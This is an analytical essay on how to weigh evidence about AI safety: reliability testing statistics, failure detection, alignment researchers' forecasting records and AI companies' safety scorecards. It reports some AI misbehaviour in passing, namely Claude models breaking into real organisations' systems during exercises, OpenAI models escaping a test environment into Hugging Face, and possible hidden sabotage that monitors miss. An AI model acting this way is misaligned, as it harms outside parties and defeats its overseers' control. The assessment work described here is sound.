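Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests it takes to justify a 99 per cent chance that a program will handle the next 46 tasks correctly. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the totals are 4,602 tests with no failures, 9,229 with one and 13,855 with two, so each failure adds about as many tests as were needed with none. In one of their conservative versions, the totals for the same three cases are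 46,861, 52,320 and 75,760. The first failure raises that total by only 12 per cent, but the total with no failures is already about ten times as high as in the first calculation.

Sometimes no amount of further testing can establish a 99 per cent chance of 46 successes in a row, which requires a failure rate of about 1 in 4,600 or lower. Suppose the assessor's beliefs don't distinguish between rates from 1 in a million to 1 in 4,000. After one failure, the least favourable prior rules out near-perfect software and assigns all the probability in that range to 1 in 4,000, which is too high. More tests without failures can't help, because the assessor has no basis for preferring a lower rate.

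A developer may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing.

### When a failure would be reassuring

The calculations above assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for doubt about this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, which considers software such as a nuclear plant's protection system. Their assessor thinks there is a small chance, say 5 per cent, that the results are positively correlated, so that successes tend to cluster. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the software rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

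An invented example shows why. Before testing, an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The program is good and fails independently once in 100,000 tests (75 per cent).
- The program is bad and fails independently once in 10,000 tests (20 per cent).
- The program is bad, but all the tests share one outcome and will almost certainly all be passes, perhaps because they are all too easy (5 per cent).

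The table gives the probability that the program is good after different results.

| Number of tests | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 43% | over 99.9% |

After 30,000 clean tests, the second possibility is very unlikely. Beyond that point, a longer clean run is evidence against the program being good, because even a good program should fail occasionally. A good program has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300,000 tests in a row, whereas passing them all is almost certain if the tests can't expose the fault. One failure among many successes rules out the third possibility, since tests that share one outcome can't give mixed results. A failure still lowers the assessor's confidence in a short run, but in a long run it leaves the assessor more confident than a clean record would.

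The fall towards zero depends on the pessimistic assumption that a good program fails as often as its goal allows. If the program might be perfect, as a simple reactor-protection system might be, confidence levels off instead. In the example, if the good program never failed, confidence would approach 94 per cent and go no higher. Perfect software and tests that can't find the faults both produce clean results for ever, so we can't distinguish between them from a clean run, however long it is.

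Even a slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from a long run without failures. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 tests and no failures. If the tests are certainly independent, the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000 with 99 per cent confidence. If there is a 0.35 per cent chance that they are positively correlated, that limit rises to 1 in 10.

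An assessor can check whether tests work by running them on a system with a known fault, rather than waiting for a failure to occur by chance. The tests behind an auditor's clean report on an AI model need the same kind of check.

### Old evidence and new releases

A long run without failures is evidence about the version that produced it, and developers keep replacing their AI models. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without failure and whose manufacturer then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million failure-free miles, and if the assessor is 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million.

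The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the old version met its goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who could directly justify the same 90 per cent for the new version would do better to start again.

In the earlier example of routine claims, reliable developers were accurate 99 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 80 per cent. If car manufacturers were equally accurate about updates, relying on an unreliable manufacturer's word instead of a reliable one's would require about 150 million extra miles of testing.

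After a point, more evidence from old operating conditions adds little confidence about new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to new conditions and completes 200 test scenarios without a failure. Those scenarios alone give the assessor 84 per cent confidence in its safety. Adding 1,000 scenarios without a failure from the old conditions raises that to about 90 per cent, and any more from the old conditions add very little.

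A trend of improvement across versions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 51 months of data from the self-driving car company Waymo, covering 528 occasions when a human driver had to take over. The models were useful for planning tests, but they could not give high confidence in the safety of the latest version, because its changes might have broken the trend. The same limit applies to the record of a developer whose last five AI models were each safer than the one before.

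Releasing a system in stages limits the damage if the old record turns out to be misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction about the next. An AI developer could do the same by giving a new model to a few users first, as long as the developer doesn't change the model between stages.

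People may also start using the same model differently. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's 3,000 clean trials involved running code, and that after release half of its work does. Only 30 trials tested the new use, and they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent when the model runs code. The overall rate could therefore be nearly 5 per cent, although the rule of three suggested it was below 0.1 per cent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the general point that a clean test puts no limit on failures in real use without some assumption linking the two. It found that the prompts in two popular tests resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled real users' requests. That comparison covered ordinary use, though, and the tests may be closer to what attackers send.

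### Failures that nobody notices

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking three questions before accepting that a treatment caused no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. All three apply to AI. A security flaw that a model writes into a customer's code may go unnoticed for months, so a model with no known failures last month may still have caused some.

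Suppose that each failure has a 20 per cent chance of being noticed. The probability that a trial produces a noticed failure is then 0.2 × u, and the rule of three limits only that:

0.2 × u ≈ 3/n, so u ≈ 15/n

If a developer notices only one in five failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 200 after 3,000 trials with no noticed failures. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 15,000 trials, five times as many as with perfect detection. In general, the number of trials needed is the number needed with perfect detection divided by the chance of noticing a failure.

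The extra trials may be easy to get for a widely used AI model. At a million conversations a day, 12,000 more take about 17 minutes. It is much harder to establish that the chance of noticing a failure is 20 per cent. If it were 2 per cent, the claim would require 150,000 trials. One way to estimate this chance is to insert known failures into the conversations and count how many the monitoring catches, though real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

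Multiplying the trials by five works only if every kind of failure has the same 20 per cent chance of being noticed. A monitor might catch every abusive reply, because these are obvious, but never catch quiet sabotage. If abusive replies make up a fifth of all failures, its overall detection rate is still 20 per cent, but even 15 million clean conversations would provide no evidence about sabotage. An official should therefore ask for a separate detection rate for each kind of failure that matters, and treat any kind the monitor can't detect as untested.

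## Judging alignment researchers by their predictions

An alignment researcher may make only a few checkable predictions in a decade, whereas a jailbreak filter can face 3,000 attacks in one test. Nobody can check the researcher's most important claims in time, such as the claim that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. An official deciding whether to believe such a claim has to look at the researcher's other predictions, and people disagree sharply about how to interpret them.

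### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the worry that AI systems with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. In 2022 Yudkowsky began to write as if this outcome were almost certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people should be wary of adopting that estimate just because it was Yudkowsky's, and gave six examples from Yudkowsky's record.

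Garfinkel counts two of Yudkowsky's predictions as clear failures. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three other examples are open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power finding a few key insights and building an AI that could rewrite itself and quickly transform the world. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better, though a sudden jump could still come. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large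 gaps. In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky relied on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Critics later found that these arguments imply very little. Garfinkel's sixth example is that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He described his own examples as "cherry-picked" and expected a fuller survey to make Yudkowsky look better. He hoped the selection was still fair, since Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

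In a later comment, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen his examples. After reading old papers and mailing lists, he had the impression that some dramatic and overconfident prediction had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, then dropped the claim that they were representative because he wasn't sure he could defend it. He also conceded that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about deference.

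The claim he dropped would have made the list much stronger, because if Yudkowsky had made only five career-guiding predictions and all five had failed, the list would leave out no successes. A critic who picks failures from a long record may leave out successes, and without that claim the list has this weakness. The two clear failures are also about 25 years old and only two years apart. They probably share a cause, so together they are little more evidence than a single failure.

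Some commenters compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied, fairly convincingly, that very few 20-year-olds decide a technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years trying to prevent it, and that the prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today. The prediction is some evidence of a lasting tendency towards overconfidence, but it can't show how strong that tendency still is.

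### Why people with new ideas have mixed records

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that many people rely on him too much. But he thought Garfinkel's conclusion was plainly false. He argued that if nobody could write a similar post about other researchers, it was mostly because they had never made big claims. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground.

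Ngo also pointed out that some people state the conclusion their own reasoning leads to, while others first adjust it towards what their colleagues think. Adjusting makes a researcher look better calibrated. But if everyone defers to the researchers who adjust, they are deferring to views that were already partly based on deference, and people with new ideas lose influence.

Under the earlier figures, the best researchers' bold claims are right 20 per cent of the time and other researchers' are right 1 per cent of the time. These figures support Ngo's point about counting failures. Suppose a researcher makes 33 bold predictions and three come true. Counting only the 30 failures would divide the odds that this researcher is one of the best by about 600, but counting all 33 results would multiply those odds by about 13. A colleague who never predicted anything would stay at the starting odds,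 well below the researcher with 30 failures.

But the same record looks terrible if the researcher was 90 per cent sure of each prediction, because about 30 of the 33 should then have come true.

### Finding ideas and estimating probabilities

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was original, but replied to Ngo that unusually original thinkers don't necessarily have unusually reliable probabilities. The first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously, for example, is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. People can be early to an idea because they become confident too easily, and they may grow attached to it. Those who dismissed the idea at first and accepted it later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel would still give pioneers somewhat more weight, all else being equal.

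An official can score the two abilities separately and use both scores. When the researcher with three successes in 33 makes a new prediction with 90 per cent confidence, the official should study it carefully but put its probability closer to 9 per cent, which is how often the researcher's past predictions have come true. A 9 per cent chance of a disaster that most people have never considered still deserves a lot of attention.

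Nobody in the dispute could calculate either score for Yudkowsky, because no one had a full list of his predictions and they couldn't agree on what his main one was. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent. Ngo guessed about 95 per cent, because he thought the higher figure left out the possibility of "miracles". Humanity's survival is 500 times as probable under Ngo's guess as under the figure Shah had heard.

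Ngo's main evidence of Yudkowsky's success was that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible, had shifted strongly towards his views over the previous decade. This shift is good evidence only to the extent that members checked the arguments for themselves, and Garfinkel suspected that many had deferred. Another commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, had reached a similar estimate of the danger. Someone replied that a person who disagreed would have been unlikely to get the job.

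### How much partial deference changes a decision

Ngo thought exact probabilities rarely matter when deciding whom to listen to. Shah disagreed, because people who have to act now can reach very different answers depending on whose probabilities they use. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction matters in only one future in 10,000. Shah put the chance of doom below 50 per cent, which would leave that work with more than half of its value.

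Shah's other example was a project to help Yudkowsky do more research. He guessed that Yudkowsky would consider this about 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work, whereas Shah considered it 10 to 100 times less important. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. He also argued that the project's value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Suppose that Yudkowsky thinks this 90 per cent likely and all other researchers think it 10 per cent likely. A funder gives Yudkowsky's view a weight w and multiplies his probability by d to correct for overconfidence:

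value = w × d × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.1

Ngo set w at 0.3 and d at 0.5, which gives 0.205. Partial deference therefore raises the project's value from 0.1 to about 0.2. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a grant decision in a field this uncertain. The table shows what happens when his assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Value without deference | Value with partial deference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
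| Ngo's figures | 0.1 | 0.205 | 2.1 |
| No correction for overconfidence | 0.1 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| No correction, and a weight of 80% for Yudkowsky | 0.1 | 0.74 | 7.4 |
| Other researchers think the claims 30% likely | 0.3 | 0.345 | 1.2 |
| Other researchers think the claims 1% likely | 0.01 | 0.142 | 14 |

The third row describes the kind of reader Garfinkel was worried about, one who gives a lot of weight to Yudkowsky's stated views. The last two rows show that the factor of two depends heavily on how unlikely everyone else considers the claims.

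Shah also objected to the assumption that everyone would value the project equally if the claims were true. On that assumption, he wrote, two people who think it 70 and 50 per cent likely that a deworming charity's supporters are right can disagree about the charity's value by a factor of only 1.4, however much good it might do. Shah guessed that if other alignment work has a value of 1, Yudkowsky would value the project at 1,000 and everyone else would value it at 0.1 at most. If the funder halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it a weight of 30 per cent, the project is worth about 150, or 1,500 times the others' estimate.

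Shah is right that Ngo's calculation leaves out the size of the benefit. But if it is included, giving Yudkowsky even a 1 per cent weight makes the project worth about five times as much as all other alignment work. Averaging values in this way lets whoever makes the most extravagant claim control the budget.

Averaging has the opposite effect when the extreme view is that something is almost worthless. Suppose a funder gives 30 per cent weight to Yudkowsky's view, taken as a 99.99 per cent chance of doom, and 70 per cent weight to a 50 per cent chance. The average chance of surviving AI is then 35 per cent, so pandemic prevention keeps 70 per cent of the value it would have at a 50 per cent chance of doom. Deferring fully to Yudkowsky would cut that value 5,000-fold.

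Ngo's strongest objection was that it makes no sense to borrow Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger without also borrowing his low estimate of how much funding could reduce it. Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, illustrates the problem with a university application. The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose one researcher thinks a danger is 90 per cent likely and gives a project a 10 per cent chance of removing it, while another thinks the danger is 10 per cent likely and gives the project a 90 per cent chance. Each believes the project has a 9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. An official who averages their answers to each question gets 50 per cent for both. Multiplying those averages gives the project a 25 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, almost three times what either researcher believes.

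Ngo's alternative is to ask what each view's supporters recommend doing, and to divide resources among the views according to how useful their supporters' past advice has been. Overconfidence then matters less, because someone who is 90 per cent sure of a claim may recommend the same project as someone who is 50 per cent sure. Shah thought this reasonable, but noted that reducing a view's share from 50 to 30 per cent still moves a fifth of the budget. Ngo concedes that there is much less evidence about how people's advice turned out than about their predictions, so an official will often still have to judge by predictions.

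The better approach depends on the decision. Someone dividing a research budget can fund several views, so they care mainly about finding good ideas. An official who must either allow or block a model's release can't split the decision, and needs to know whether the risk is closer to 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The dispute about Yudkowsky relied on scattered remarks, many of them without probabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, collected numerical forecasts from 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. It aimed partly to find out whether people who predict the near future well have particular views about long-run risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, which the organisers analysed in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy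 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
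| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on language models improving quickly. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they count as 1.6 independent results and favour the experts by only about 5 to 1.

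The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected about half as much. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism among experts about the technologies they study.

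Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

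The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about numbers that change slowly. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone would notice a real danger, as with the forecaster who always says "no tornadoes". The rules still set a minimum standard, and if a researcher's record is no better than a straight line drawn through past data, the official should not treat it as evidence of special insight.

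Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. Neither side can therefore claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with it. For example, an official can't dismiss a researcher's high estimate of the danger on the grounds that accurate forecasters give low ones.

The tournament could easily have missed a real connection between short-run forecasting skill and estimates of long-run risk, so its result does not prove that such skill is useless for judging that risk. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3, and luck caused 70 per cent of the variation in forecasting scores. The measured correlation would then average only about 0.16, and with 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction.

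The questions also covered the wrong subjects for judging alignment researchers. They were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and how fast AI would improve. Someone can predict AI systems' test scores well without knowing whether those systems will deceive their developers. The next large set of outcomes is due in 2030.

### Forecasts of AI progress scored since then

Yudkowsky does have one success that involved a numerical forecast, and it concerns the same olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of being able to win gold by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as 16 per cent. Because gold was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast, Christiano offered to double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own if it happened, and otherwise to raise his own relative weight by a factor of 1.1.

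One commenter called the doubling far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, since neither man had studied the question closely. Christiano mostly agreed. Doubling is correct for comparing the two numbers, but the official wants to know who understands AI better. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the numbers reflect the two men's understanding of AI, and that otherwise a gold medal has a probability of 12 per cent whichever man understands AI better. The probability of a gold medal is then 12.4 per cent if Yudkowsky understands AI better and 11.6 per cent if Christiano does, so Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's should rise by a factor of only 1.07.

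The result also supports a small change. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had warned that winning gold might depend on an easy set of problems.

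Forecasters also underestimated AI in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while forecasts by Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress, so their skill at forecasting world events evidently did not carry over to AI.

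By 2025, forecasters who followed AI closely were doing better. Epoch AI scored an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
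| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts look much better than the tournament's, but they covered only one year, and a group's median is usually more accurate than its members. The survey was also still open when news came out that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath. The respondents were unusually confident about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet the respondents underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half.

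Respondents also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They did better on cybersecurity and on model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to avoid being shut down, giving chances of 60 and 65 per cent that those ratings would rise from low to medium. Both did. These questions were more directly about safety than the test scores were, but answering them partly meant predicting the company's behaviour, since OpenAI assigns the ratings itself.

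People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that this is possible because two people can agree that test scores will rise quickly but disagree about whether high scores bring such machines any closer. More questions about test scores won't show which of them is right.

An official should look instead for near-term questions on which the researchers' theories disagree, such as whether next year's models will sabotage code when they believe nobody is watching. Such questions can be hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Yudkowsky could also make a surprising prediction. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days". If a theory's predictions differ from those of its rivals only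 about the catastrophe itself, the official can't use a track record to judge it and has to examine the arguments.

### Researchers with almost no record

New researchers have few predictions to score, so people judge them by job applications, interviews and first impressions. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan argues that these are poor evidence of ability. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Interview results depend on nerves, the time of day and whether the candidate has recently solved a similar problem. Chan has also heard of an organisation that rejected a strong candidate because of a clerical error and later hired them for the same job.

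One rejection should matter little. Suppose 10 per cent of the applicants to a training programme would become good researchers, and the programme accepts 15 per cent of them and 4 per cent of the others. A rejected applicant's chance of becoming a good researcher falls only from 10 to 9 per cent, because the programme rejects nearly everyone. An accepted applicant's chance rises to 29 per cent. Five independent rejections would lower the chance to about 6 per cent, but rejections are seldom independent when every reviewer reads the same CV.

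A rejection is stronger evidence against an applicant when the programme accepts more people and selects them more accurately. If a programme accepts 80 per cent of the applicants who would become good researchers and 20 per cent of the others, one rejection lowers the chance that an applicant would become a good researcher from 10 per cent to below 3 per cent. Chan regards poor performance in a research job as stronger evidence than a failed application, but not decisive, because jobs need different skills and people improve.

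An organiser at a 2015 workshop told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI twice rejected him for internships without an interview. He later joined the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Beth Barnes, who ran that team, had twice nearly lost a job because a manager chose not to keep working with her. These cases prove that early rejections don't rule out success, but they can't show how often rejected people succeed, because Chan heard from researchers who had stayed in the field. His account of how little information reviewers have is a better argument than these cases.

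Chan advises newcomers to stop agonising over weak evidence and get better evidence by attempting the research. Similarly, when a researcher with no track record claims that a company's safeguard has a flaw, an official can ask for a demonstration. If someone else repeats the attack and it works, the researcher's reputation hardly matters.

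## Judging AI companies by their safety promises and incidents

An AI company leaves a much larger record to check than a researcher does. It publishes safety policies, describes each new model at length and sometimes reports what went wrong. But the company writes most of this record itself, and much of it would look the same if the company were careless, meaning unwilling to give up money or time to avoid harm. An action is evidence that a company is careful only if careful companies take it more often than careless ones do.

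### Promises, predictions and incidents

Companies keep many promises that a careless company would also keep. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included reporting what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that all 16 did so. Careful and careless companies both want buyers to know what their products can do, so this success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help an official tell them apart. Only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a programme against threats from its own staff. That disclosure is better evidence of care, though a careless company also has reasons to guard its most valuable property.

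Predictions about a model's safety have a similar weakness. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. No catastrophe has followed, but a careless company could have made the same prediction and been right, so Anthropic earns very little credit for the prediction.

Narrower predictions fail more often. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, because a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet. In September Anthropic wrote that its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This failure of prediction counts against Anthropic's competence, but it does little to show that Anthropic is less competent than OpenAI, whose models had also escaped from a test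 environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

The number of known incidents depends on how careful a company is, how many people use its models, how hard it looks for problems and how much it admits. A careless company will have more incidents for the same amount of use, but it may also find and report fewer of them, so a company with fewer known incidents may be the less careful one.

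### Why costly acts count for more

Suppose 95 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones would publish a safety policy. Publishing one then multiplies the odds that a company is careful by only 1.2, while failing to publish divides them by 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that had published the safety frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul and six that had not. If the percentages above applied to these frameworks, an official would learn more about a company from its failure to publish than from its publishing.

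A company loses sales when it withholds a finished model, and a careless company would rather make the sales. If a model did badly in safety tests, perhaps 60 per cent of careful companies would withhold it, but only 6 per cent of careless ones would. Withholding it would then multiply the odds that a company is careful by 10.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's yearly revenue rate in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. If a four-month delay cost a company of that size a tenth of its revenue in those months, it would lose about $670 million. SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A company of that size takes in $1 million in 26 minutes, so the fine does little to make a published policy a costly signal.

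An expensive act is weak evidence that a company is careful if a careless company would also have had reasons to do it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record partly by pointing out that it held back its Mythos model for four months. According to the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. A careless company might also hold back such a model, either to avoid lawsuits and government action or to advertise the model's power. The American government did order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, within days of its release in June. If 90 per cent of careful companies and 30 per cent of careless ones would have held Mythos back, the delay counts 3 to 1 in Anthropic's favour,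 rather than the 10 to 1 it would count if only 9 per cent of careless companies would have done so.

A promise to pause is also much weaker evidence when the company measures its own models. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required matching safeguards or a pause when a model reached certain capability thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But outsiders can't tell whether a company's model really was below the threshold or the company persuaded itself that it was.

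### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to score how well companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two scorers working independently agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the team then discussed the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

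A zero in this study means that the scorers didn't find enough evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Apple got 4 points out of 30, so it may have kept anywhere from four of these promises to all 30. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies got zero for this, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Wang and colleagues concede that publishing security details can weaken security, and that most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything.

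Some of the successes are doubtful too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they make no models that produce either. An official should record those companies' promises as untested. The study favours openness by design, since it recommends that future commitments require public proof. Its findings largely agree with a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven signatories directly and got six replies.

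Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise rather than what they do. They marked 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, and the median of all 12 was 18. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54 per cent.

A framework loses marks for saying that the company "may consider" a step instead of promising to take it. The score therefore partly measures how easily an outsider could catch the company breaking its word. A company can't break a sufficiently vague promise, so keeping one is no evidence of care. But a good framework doesn't guarantee good conduct. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

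The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent. They disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score so that companies and others can challenge the scores. They scored Anthropic on the May 2025 version of its policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

The Future of Life Institute assesses AI companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five companies also answered its questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

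| Company | White House commitments with evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

OpenAI's scores of 83 and 33 per cent are compatible, because a company can show that it kept easy promises while its framework includes little about hard ones. The three scorecards rank the companies in much the same order, but they aren't independent, because all of them rely heavily on what companies publish, and the institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four categories. Stelling and colleagues also assume, but don't test, that a better framework goes with lower risk.

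The institute is an advocate as well as a scorer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, mentions a statement in favour of banning superintelligence until developers can control it and the public backs it. The institute runs that statement as a project of its own. Endorsing the statement and answering the institute's questionnaire are both indicators in the index. They belong to an area with ten indicators, so they can't explain why Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI, but they could easily affect a close ranking.

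### A list of violations

The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, records cases in which companies broke or weakened their safety policies. Gallagher describes several of these cases and gives the companies' replies.

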